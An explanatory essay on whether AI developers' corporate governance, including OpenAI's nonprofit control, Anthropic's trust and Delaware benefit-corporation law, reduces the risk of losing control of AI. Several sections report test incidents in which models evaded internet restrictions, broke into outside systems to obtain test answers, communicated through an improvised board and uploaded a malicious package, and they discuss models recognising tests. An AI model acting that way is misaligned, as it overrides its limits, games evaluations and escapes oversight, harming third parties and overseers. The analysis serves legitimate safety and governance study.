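# Corporate governance structure as a hedge against loss of control over advanced AI

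## What is loss of control, and what does a company's legal form have to do with it?

Corporate governance is the set of rules and offices through which people direct a company. It covers who owns the company, who elects its board, whom the board has to serve, and who can overrule whom. For most companies, this concerns investors and their lawyers. It became a question of AI safety because two of the companies that train the most capable AI models ("developers") wrote public commitments into their legal form. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a charity appoints the board of the commercial company. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, trustees with no financial stake elect most of the directors. Both arrangements are meant to give the legal power to refuse a dangerous decision to someone who has no duty to put profit first. Critics say that the founding documents are vague, that hardly anyone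 can enforce them, and that they fail under enough pressure from investors, staff, competitors or governments.

### What people mean by losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, reserves the term "loss of control" for severe cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines the term more broadly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's definition, which covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

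Loss of control here means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably correct or stop them. This is a lower bar than requiring that recovery be impossible, and it is more useful for judging companies because a board has to act while recovery is still possible.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, severe loss of control requires three things. First, AI systems need the capability to undermine control, which includes hiding their actions from overseers, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to switch them off. Second, they need a propensity to use that capability, either because someone instructs them to or because they are misaligned, meaning that their behaviour conflicts with what developers, users or society intended. Third, people have to run them in a setting that gives them the opportunity,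 for example with an internet connection or permission to execute code and move money.

Managers at an AI developer affect the risk of losing control when they choose whether to train a more capable model, how much to spend on testing its behaviour, and what to connect it to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that loss of control could also result from deliberate human decisions to release systems that plan and act with great autonomy.

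Loss of control could be sudden or gradual. A model might get past its safeguards and copy itself to outside servers before anyone responds, or people might hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction between "active" loss, where systems work against oversight, and "passive" loss, where people rely on them too much. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because active loss can also be slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers the gradual form more likely, with models gaining influence across social and economic life.

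If a company loses control of an AI suddenly, its board of directors won't have time to meet, so the directors can only help by acting beforehand, for example by ordering tests, refusing a training run or limiting access. If the loss is gradual, the board will have time to meet but may never face a single decision that looks dangerous enough to veto.

Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that researchers had seen AI systems resist shutdown only in certain laboratory settings. It also judged that existing agents could not yet operate autonomously for long periods, but that assessment was soon out of date.

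In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to the test. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Meta also reported a case, which IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* discusses alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic. In these tests, the companies had given the models offensive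 cybersecurity tasks and reduced the usual safeguards.

None of this was loss of control in the severe sense. OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the main model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt to evade oversight. The OpenAI case does come close to loss of control by the lower bar. Its agents were extracting credentials from Hugging Face's servers on July 11, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alert that led to their discovery until July 19.

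An internal team at OpenAI also saw an early sign in late May, when it observed an agent using an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Directors are further removed from the lab's work than those leaders were.

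### Who decides, and who can overrule them

In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect the directors. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company with other managers. Four kinds of decision bear on loss of control: whether to train a model, use it inside the company, release it, or shut it down once something goes wrong. Executives and senior researchers make nearly all of these decisions, though a board may review the largest. Stockholders make none of them, and if they object, their main remedy is to elect other directors.

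A company's legal form affects control over its AI indirectly, by determining who chooses the board that appoints the executives who make decisions. This usually makes little difference, since a chief executive with the board's confidence does much the same things under any charter. It matters when the board, or whoever chooses it, wants to overrule or remove the chief executive.

It also matters which decisions the power to say no covers. Much of the public argument is about releases, which are visible. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the charity's board, can halt the release of a model, according to the *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that follows the company's restructuring. But the model mainly responsible for the July intrusion was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a veto over releases alone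 would not have covered it. The SSC's remit is wider, covering safety and security practices across OpenAI, and OpenAI (2026) assigned the committee to oversee the review that followed the intrusion.

Lawyers have fairly few tools for changing the chain of authority from stockholder to executive, and understanding the rest of the subject requires knowing them.

A company's *charter*, formally its certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that sets its purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries. (The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is a statement of principles, not a charter in this sense.) The *bylaws* set working rules, such as how directors call a meeting and how many must attend. If the bylaws conflict with the charter, the charter prevails.

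A *share class* is a group of shares with identical rights. A *voting right* is the power, attached to a share, to vote on matters such as the election of directors. Founders can separate ownership of a company from control of it by giving share classes different voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes two such classes. One is held mainly by strategic business partners and shares in the company's value but ordinarily has no vote. The other is held by the trustees and has no economic rights, but generally lets them elect a majority of the board.

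Even people who know the field well confuse ownership with control. Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, infers from the charity's 26% stake in the commercial company that it has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. The stake is a claim on the company's value. The charity's control comes from separate voting rights, which let it appoint every director of the commercial company and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Ebrahim also objects that nearly the same people sit on both boards and can hardly oversee themselves, which is harder to answer.

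*Fiduciary duty* is the legal duty of directors or trustees to act with care and loyalty for the parties or purpose they serve. Directors of an ordinary business corporation owe it to the company and its stockholders. Courts give them wide latitude, and a board can usually defend a cautious decision as good for the business in the long run. A board that openly gave up a large profit purely to benefit outsiders would have a weaker defense. The remaining terms describe ways to change who or what that loyalty is owed to.

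A *nonprofit* has no owners and must use its money to serve a stated mission. Ebrahim explains that its board members may not take a share of the earnings. A nonprofit can still own or control a business whose investors take profits, which makes it a nonprofit parent.

A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. The board largely decides how to weigh these against each other.

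A *purpose trust* is a trust whose trustees pursue a purpose rather than the benefit of particular people. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the trust) is a purpose trust formed under Delaware law, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). This form suits a mission such as the good of humanity, which has no specific list of beneficiaries. But it also means that no beneficiary has a financial reason to monitor the trustees.

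### The legal forms of the leading developers

Anthropic and OpenAI combine these tools differently. Anthropic's charter states its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Its trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), published when the shares began trading on November 19.

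OpenAI's charter provision is narrower and, on its face, stricter. On safety and security issues, directors "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider stockholders' financial interests, according to the clause quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba (the Chinese company behind the Qwen models) have no comparable provision.

| Developer | Legal form, December 2026 | Who elects the board | Safety duty in the charter |
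|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC (OpenAI Group) under a nonprofit parent (the OpenAI Foundation); not listed on a stock exchange | The Foundation appoints every director | Yes: directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues |
| Anthropic | PBC; listed since November 2026 | The trust elects four of seven; stockholders elect the others, with the co-founders holding 50.1% of that vote | In part: directors must balance "responsible development" of AI against other interests |
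| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed business corporation | Alphabet's stockholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes | None |
| Meta | Listed business corporation | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | None |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a business corporation listed since June 2026 | SpaceX's stockholders; Elon Musk holds most of the votes | None |
| Alibaba | Listed company incorporated in the Cayman Islands | Shareholders; a partnership of senior managers can nominate a simple majority of directors | None |

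Founders, rather than the stock market, control the companies in the bottom four rows. Zuckerberg and Musk can each outvote all other stockholders, and Page and Brin together can do so or come close. A founder in that position could stop a training run over safety fears and keep control even if investors were angry, but could also replace any director who wanted to stop one. Control is concentrated at these companies as well, but no stated public purpose binds the people who have it.

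At Alibaba, a small inner group can nominate most of the board, which is similar to what Anthropic's trustees do. But special rights over board seats protect whatever their holders care about, and the members of Alibaba's group are senior managers with their own money in the company and no safety mission.

The "yes" in OpenAI's row needs qualifying, because the mission that directors must consider does not mention safety. It is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, benefits all of humanity. An earlier version in OpenAI's tax filings referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity", and Ebrahim, who noticed that "safely" had been dropped, thinks its absence will make the boards hard to hold to account. The mission-only clause partly makes up for the omission, since it specifies which interests directors must ignore. But neither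 that clause nor the word "responsible" in Anthropic's charter gives a director who is deciding whether to halt a training run a test for how much risk is too much.

Five of the six companies in the table now have public stockholders. The exception, OpenAI, is reportedly considering a listing in 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

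## Why might binding a developer's legal form lower the risk?

Supporters of these structures don't have to assume that AI executives are reckless. They only have to assume that caution is expensive, and that the people who decide how much of it to buy usually share in the profits. Their argument has four premises:

1. Safety work and delay cost money and market position.
2. Directors of an ordinary company feel pressure to avoid those costs.
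3. A company that promises early on to bear the costs will have more reason to break the promise later, when keeping it has become expensive.
4. A legal form that founders fix in advance can remove the temptation, or move the decision to people who do not profit from it.

If all four claims are true, a developer with the right legal form should make fewer dangerous decisions than an ordinary company in the same position. Each claim needs some qualification.

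### How far the premises hold

Developers' own accounts strongly suggest that caution costs money. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety work is "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, and that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company had already disclosed that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July 2026.

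Delay is expensive too. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who has the authority to stop AI development, cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, with many of the commitments lasting years. A company with such commitments keeps paying for them during a pause, while its rivals keep training.

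Developers do sometimes accept the cost of delaying a model. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Later in September 2026 it held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Much of the time, public benefit and commercial success may not conflict. When Anthropic announced its trust, it wrote that the two usually support each other in day-to-day decisions, and that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in those. It had designed the trust for extreme events. So the argument for binding a developer's legal form concerns a few very high-stakes decisions.

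Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. In Anthropic's view, all the key mechanisms of accountability in corporate law therefore push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. This pressure is most direct in young companies. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how venture capital firms that buy into a start-up typically insist on board seats and often hold most of the votes between them. This gives them influence over budgets and the hiring and firing of senior managers.

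Stockholders have less power over a company when its shares are widely held. Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, reviewed who can influence how a company handles AI, from managers and staff to rivals and governments. They note that replacing a board is expensive and rare, and that activist investors ran 205 campaigns in 2019 but won only 76 board seats. Managers therefore have considerable freedom, though they often respond to investors anyway, especially when the share price is at stake. At a founder-controlled company such as Meta, the founder may race for profit or prestige, and changing what directors owe to stockholders won't remove that motive.

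Stockholders' interests partly overlap with the public's, because a catastrophe would hurt them too. But stockholders collect the profit from a risky release, while most of the harm would fall on people with no stake in the company. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an *externality*. Anthropic argues that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that reflect how a deal affects them, whereas the general public has no contract with the company and no way to charge it for the risk. Ordinary corporate governance serves outsiders less well as externalities grow, and Anthropic thinks AI's may be larger than any before.

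One piece of evidence weakens the case for special structures. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed it within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes their new position as safety over growth, even at a cost. Two of those companies, Google DeepMind and xAI, have no safety duty in their charters, so leaders can evidently come to favor caution without one. But endorsing an essay requires almost no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence against the premises, which are about what happens when caution becomes expensive.

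A start-up without a product can easily promise to put safety first. The promise becomes harder to keep once the company has customers, close rivals and investors who paid for growth. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that the plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its investor prospectus in 2004, but the words had no legal force and critics accuse the company of abandoning them, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* quotes Jan Leike, who quit as one of OpenAI's safety leaders in May 2024, complaining that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint suggests that companies do break such promises, but it also counts against the idea that legal form prevents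 this, since a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI at the time.

Founders who want to bind their successors can write a fixed rule or specify who decides. A rule is harder to evade, but founders know little about the systems their company will be building in five years. In 2023, for example, Amodei saw little sense in slowing AI down, because models could not yet act coherently as agents. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that by September 2026 Amodei believed an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially. A charter that had made the 2023 view binding would now obstruct what Amodei wants.

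This is a reason to choose who will decide and leave the decision open, which is roughly what Anthropic did. John Morley, a law professor at Yale, advised Anthropic on the trust's design with the lawyers David Berger and Amy Simmerman. They wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority rises over time. The company may need to correct mistakes in an untried design early on, but it needs commitment more as its technology becomes more powerful.

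### Five ways a legal form could change a decision

The mildest change is to let directors weigh a public benefit against stockholders' returns, as a public benefit corporation (PBC) does. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, cites Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as a case where this matters. He told Boston 25 News that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by rejecting the offer, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. An AI developer's board could face a similar bid from a buyer with weaker safety standards.

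Legal permission to balance public interests against profit only helps a director who already wants to be cautious and fears the legal consequences. Anthropic acknowledged in its explanation of the trust that the public benefit corporation form grants this permission but doesn't make directors accountable to the public or give them a reason to care about its interests. OpenAI's mission-only clause goes further by turning the permission into a duty.

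Anthropic created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", whose trustees vote on board seats but have no financial interest in the company. Directors who want to keep their seats have to satisfy whoever controls those seats, so trustees can influence a company without giving it instructions. For example, Anthropic says trustees could give executives reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect them against attacks by governments, instead of putting speed to market above everything else.

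This works slowly and indirectly. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, even after gaining the right to elect most of the board. Only the directors could do that. Changing directors may be a good way to alter a testing budget or a security policy, but it is a clumsy way to stop a particular model from being released next week.

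Requiring the trust's support also slows down safe decisions. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied these arrangements, told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that this requirement can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Someone worried about loss of control may welcome some delay, provided that rivals don't use the time to overtake.

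A veto can block a decision directly. OpenAI's SSC can stop a release without replacing a director or persuading the chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this authority to the checks before a rocket launch, when controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" stops the launch, even if no one else is persuaded. They distinguish the power to stop something from the power to recommend that someone else stop it, and they regard a power to stop that has never been used or tested as unproven.

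The holder of a veto still needs a proposal to block, however, and a gradual loss of control may never produce one.

**Limits on investors' returns.** Suppose a company can choose between a cautious plan that is certain to earn its investors $100 billion and a hasty plan that has an 80% chance of earning them $300 billion and otherwise earns them nothing. The hasty plan is worth $240 billion to them on average, so they will press for it. If a cap limits their return to $100 billion, the hasty plan is worth only $80 billion on average, and they will prefer the cautious one.

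A cap has no such effect on a company that is still far below it. If the cautious plan earned $40 billion and the hasty one $100 billion, with the odds unchanged, the expected returns would be $40 billion and $80 billion, and investors would favour haste with or without the cap. OpenAI capped investors' returns until its 2025 restructuring. Anthropic has no cap, but its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge weakens their personal motive for profit but doesn't remove it, since founders who care about the causes they fund will still want the shares to be worth more.

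A legal commitment can also change how a developer's staff behave. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, which gives them leverage over managers. Cihon, Schuett and Baum recount that in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a US military drone project, and Google later withdrew. A public-benefit purpose could attract staff who care about safety, and they could quote it when they object. But staff can also turn against a cautious board, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

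There is stronger evidence that rivals copy each other's policies than that they copy each other's legal forms. When IBM stopped selling facial recognition to police in 2020, Amazon and Microsoft soon followed, though protests over police misconduct might have led all three to act anyway. On the day in September 2026 that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same access as an employee, OpenAI promised to do the same. By contrast, according to Gioino, when Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left senior posts at OpenAI to found AI companies, neither gave their company a body with power over investors to guard its mission.

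Regulators can build on voluntary arrangements. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks and only later became binding by statute. But a governance structure that looks respectable might also persuade lawmakers that they don't need to act. Cihon, Schuett and Baum describe a similar concern about companies' ethics principles, which can appear to serve the public interest without doing so.

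The more a legal form costs a company, the more outsiders can infer from the company's choice to adopt it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public-benefit status could lead some investors to discount its shares. Anthropic warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Investors still valued the company at more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to the Khaleej Times. They might have paid even more for an ordinary corporation, but the analyst Carolina Milanesi suggested in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that "safety credibility" is part of what they are buying. If so, a company that never intended to halt anything could also profit from the structure,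 and outsiders should infer less from it.

### What has to go right

A governance structure prevents a dangerous decision only if five conditions hold. The governing body must know about the danger in time and be willing to act. It must keep its authority until its action takes effect, without anyone amending the rules or replacing its members first. Executives and staff must obey it. Rivals must not undo the benefit by taking the same risk themselves.

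Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that control requires identifiable people who have information, authority, independence and time, and who also have something to lose if they fail to act. Disinterested trustees are weak on the last requirement. Having no money at stake removes their financial reason to approve a dangerous model, but it also leaves them without a financial reason to oppose it.

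The following example shows how quickly the effects of the conditions accumulate. The probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. They apply to decisions that an ordinary company would make but that the structure is meant to prevent.

| Condition | Middling structure | Strong structure |
|---|---|---|
| The governing body knows | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| It is willing to act | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Its authority stands | 0.5 | 0.8 |
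| Executives and staff obey | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Rivals do not undo the action | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Share of these decisions averted** | **about 5%** | **about 33%** |
| **Fall in total risk, if these decisions carry 40% of it** | **about 2%** | **about 13%** |

The share averted is the product of the five probabilities. For the middling structure, this is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0525. Multiplying by 0.4 gives a relative fall in total risk of 0.021, or 2.1%. If the total risk of losing control were 10%, the middling structure would lower it to 9.8% and the strong one to about 8.7%.

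The result is small because every condition has to hold, even though most of the numbers in the middle column don't look especially pessimistic. Improving one condition raises the result only in proportion. If the probability that authority stood were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the share averted would rise from about 5% to about 8%. Even a flawless board could avert only half of these decisions if rivals undid half its work, so it would remove at most 20% of the total risk.

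The fifth condition may be a little too strict. If Amodei is right about the value of an extra year or two, a halt could still do some good even if rivals eventually overtake the developer that halted, as long as developers use the delay to improve their safety methods.

Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that the conditions are independent, which they probably aren't. A respected and well-informed board is more likely to learn of a danger, act on it and win the staff's cooperation. Suppose that half of all structures have a 0.8 probability of meeting each condition and the other half have a 0.4 probability. The average for each condition is 0.6, and multiplying those averages gives about 8%. But the average probability of meeting all the conditions is about 17%, because the stronger half meets them all far more often than the weaker half.

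Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. Fried thinks that investors' power to terminate Anthropic's trust makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who sense strong opposition will back off. If so, the trustees keep their authority largely because they don't use it. Multiplying separate estimates of how often the trustees would act and how often their authority would stand would then give too high a figure. One solution is to estimate each probability assuming the earlier conditions hold. The multiplication is then exact, but the later probabilities are harder to estimate because there are so few cases of a board that knew of a danger and tried to act.

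Two further simplifications make the result look too favorable. The example treats every decision in the group as equally dangerous, but the most dangerous models may also be the most lucrative and so attract the strongest resistance to a halt. It also assumes that a structure never makes things worse. Fried and Idan Reiter, a co-author at Harvard, argue that mission guardians can achieve the opposite of what they intend, for instance by provoking a fight in which the cautious directors lose their seats. Occasional failures of that kind could cancel out a benefit as small as 2%.

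### Honest mistakes and sincere racers

The 40% in the example is the risk from decisions that put profit or position ahead of safety. Much of the remaining risk may come from people who mean well but are wrong. The intrusions during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic fit that description. OpenAI's staff did not understand an early warning, and a misconfiguration had left Anthropic's models online. Neither failure required anyone to choose profit over safety at the time.

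Developers also admit that they can't fully check their own models. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic told investors that models' possible awareness of being in a test is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and that unexpected abilities may go unnoticed until after release. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the results will reassure a trustee with no shares as much as a director with a large shareholding, and both will approve the release.

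A board may also sincerely believe that racing is the safe course. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's founders think the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described the same belief in 2023, reporting that Anthropic thought safety leadership required building advanced models even as it was giving up control of its board to people with a limited financial interest. There are serious reasons for this belief. Researchers need capable models to study how they fail, and a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only so much without losing their lead over China.

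But a trustee who accepts this reasoning will vote much as a profit-seeking stockholder would, at least until a model looks dangerous enough to outweigh it. A mission-only clause doesn't help, because the argument for moving fast now rests on the mission. Whether the reasoning is correct depends on how far ahead the company is, how careless its rivals are and what it does with its lead, and a director who owns no shares can still misjudge all of these.

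The best reply to both objections is that motives affect what people accept as evidence. Someone who stands to gain from a release has a reason to accept a weak test. A disinterested director loses little by asking for another month of evaluations, an outside review or an explanation of an odd result. Under their agreement with Anthropic, the trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, although the company may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The profit motive may also cause some apparently honest errors, because a company that spends too little on monitoring will make more of them. Jon Benton, who left Anthropic shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety".

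On this reply, a structure can affect more decisions than the worked example assumed. If it could also affect half of the remaining 60% of risk, it would bear on 70% of the total. The middling structure would then reduce risk by nearly 4% instead of about 2%, and the strong one by 23% instead of 13%.

That is probably generous, because asking for better evidence takes expertise as well as independence. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The head of a drug company has experience of proving a product safe before selling it, but a drug can't recognise a trial and change its behaviour, as an AI model may. If more testing can't resolve the doubt, the directors will have to decide whether to halt a model that has passed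 every test they know how to run.

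## What does a public benefit charter oblige directors to do, and who can enforce it?

Corporate law gives directors little guidance on whether to halt a model that has passed its tests. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law, so their directors must weigh the public's interests as well as the stockholders'. But courts will accept almost any balance that directors strike if they are informed and have no conflict of interest. Only stockholders can challenge that balance, and no such challenge is known to have succeeded.

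### What the statute requires

Delaware, where most large listed US companies are incorporated, created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of its corporate code. On matters those sections don't cover, a PBC follows the same law as other Delaware corporations.

A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The Delaware Code's current *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines this as a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The definition is broad enough to include access to vision products, which the eyewear company Warby Parker names as a benefit, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. The statute sets no standard for how ambitious or measurable the benefit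 must be.

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose a public benefit that includes building AI. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop" AI, and OpenAI's mission includes "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". Directors can therefore argue that they promote the benefit whether they vote to train a more capable model or vote against it, since those opposed can point to the word "responsibly" or to the good of humanity.

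Section 365(a) contains the central duty. Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute gives no weights and no order of priority. Suppose a board can release a model now or spend another six weeks testing it. The stockholders' interests may favor release and the public's may favor testing, while the named benefit could support either. Nothing in the statute determines how much risk to the public outweighs how much revenue. (OpenAI's mission-only clause removes the stockholders' side of the balance on safety and security issues.)

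Section 365(b) treats directors who have made such a choice as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

"Disinterested" has a weaker meaning here than in everyday speech. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would at an ordinary corporation. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as holding about 245 million shares, a figure that may include some options. They were worth about $31 billion at the closing price on December 4, 2026. Amodei could still legally count as disinterested when deciding whether to release a model that would raise the share price. The case for trustees without shares depends on independence in the everyday sense, which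 the statute does nothing to secure.

The same section rules out claims by the public. Directors owe no duty to a person because that person has an interest in the named benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. If a developer lost control of a model and it harmed people, those people could not sue the directors for failing to benefit humanity. They might have a claim against the company under other law, such as negligence. State attorneys general supervise charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but the PBC statute gives them no role.

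Section 366 requires the company to report to stockholders at least every two years. The report must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards used to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company doesn't have to publish the report or hire an outside auditor unless its charter or bylaws require it, though some PBCs seek certification from the nonprofit B Lab. Developers replace their leading models several times in two years, so a report on this schedule would rarely warn anyone about a particular model in time.

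### Who can sue, and how many shares it takes

Under section 367, stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or as a group. At a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

For Anthropic, the difference is very large. Its shares closed at $126.00 on December 4, 2026, which valued the company at about $1.66 trillion, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). At that price, plaintiffs would have needed 15,874 shares to reach $2 million. At the low of $73.85 on November 25, they would have needed 27,082.

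Two percent of the company, by contrast, would be about 263 million shares worth $33 billion. Even Amodei, with just under 1.9%, would have needed another investor to join him in order to sue. Anthropic's listing in November therefore allowed many more of its investors to sue. OpenAI is unlisted, so its investors still need 2%. The OpenAI Foundation has far more than that, but it has little need to sue the directors because it can replace them.

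Of all the stockholders, Anthropic's trustees have the clearest job of protecting the mission, but their trust holds a single special share with no economic rights, which probably satisfies neither ownership test for suing. Their remedy is instead to replace directors.

Investors who qualify to sue have little reason to do so for the public's sake. They would pay lawyers to win a ruling that might lower the value of their own shares, and they would rarely win money from the directors. Delaware lets a company's charter exempt directors from damages, except for serious wrongs such as bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365(c), if directors without a conflict of interest fail to balance the required interests, that failure doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. A successful plaintiff might still get a court order that stops or reverses the directors'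 decision.

A campaign group could raise $2 million, buy Anthropic shares and sue as a matter of principle, but it would have to plan ahead. In a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, section 327 generally requires the plaintiff to have owned stock when the disputed decision was made. A group that bought its shares after a dangerous release could not challenge that release with a derivative suit.

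### The first ruling

No Delaware court had directly addressed the duties of PBC directors until July 29, 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case decided that day did not involve AI, and the plaintiffs' grievance was financial.

MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash in January 2025. Two of its lenders, which also owned about a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million in exchange for the right to convert roughly $109 million of existing debt into shares. The conversion price ended up at about a seventh of the share price in a 2021 funding round. Converting the debt would raise the lenders' stake to nearly 85%.

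The board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser and looked for better offers. Stockholders with more than half the shares objected in writing and asked for a vote, which the chief executive and the company's outside counsel had also recommended. The committee approved the deal without a vote. The lenders received the right to appoint seven directors between them, and MPower could no longer change its charter without their consent.

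Stockholders with nearly 30% of the company sued. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed the case before trial, holding that section 365(b) protected the directors. The plaintiffs had conceded that the three directors were disinterested. Their complaint attacked the search for other bidders, but it did not allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the public benefit or the people the company affected. The plaintiffs also did not try to show that no sensible person would have approved the deal. That test is close to the standard for corporate waste, where a company gets literally nothing for what it gives up (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, 2026), whereas MPower got cash it urgently needed.

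If the same reasoning applied to an AI developer, a stockholder challenging a release as reckless would have to show much more than bad judgment. This could be even harder because Cook suggested that, under the stricter of two possible standards, plaintiffs must show that directors unreasonably failed to inform themselves about all three interests. Read literally, this would defeat a complaint that a board had thoroughly studied the revenue from a model but barely considered its dangers. A later court might well reject that reading, because directors who must inform themselves about all three interests fail to do so if they neglect one.

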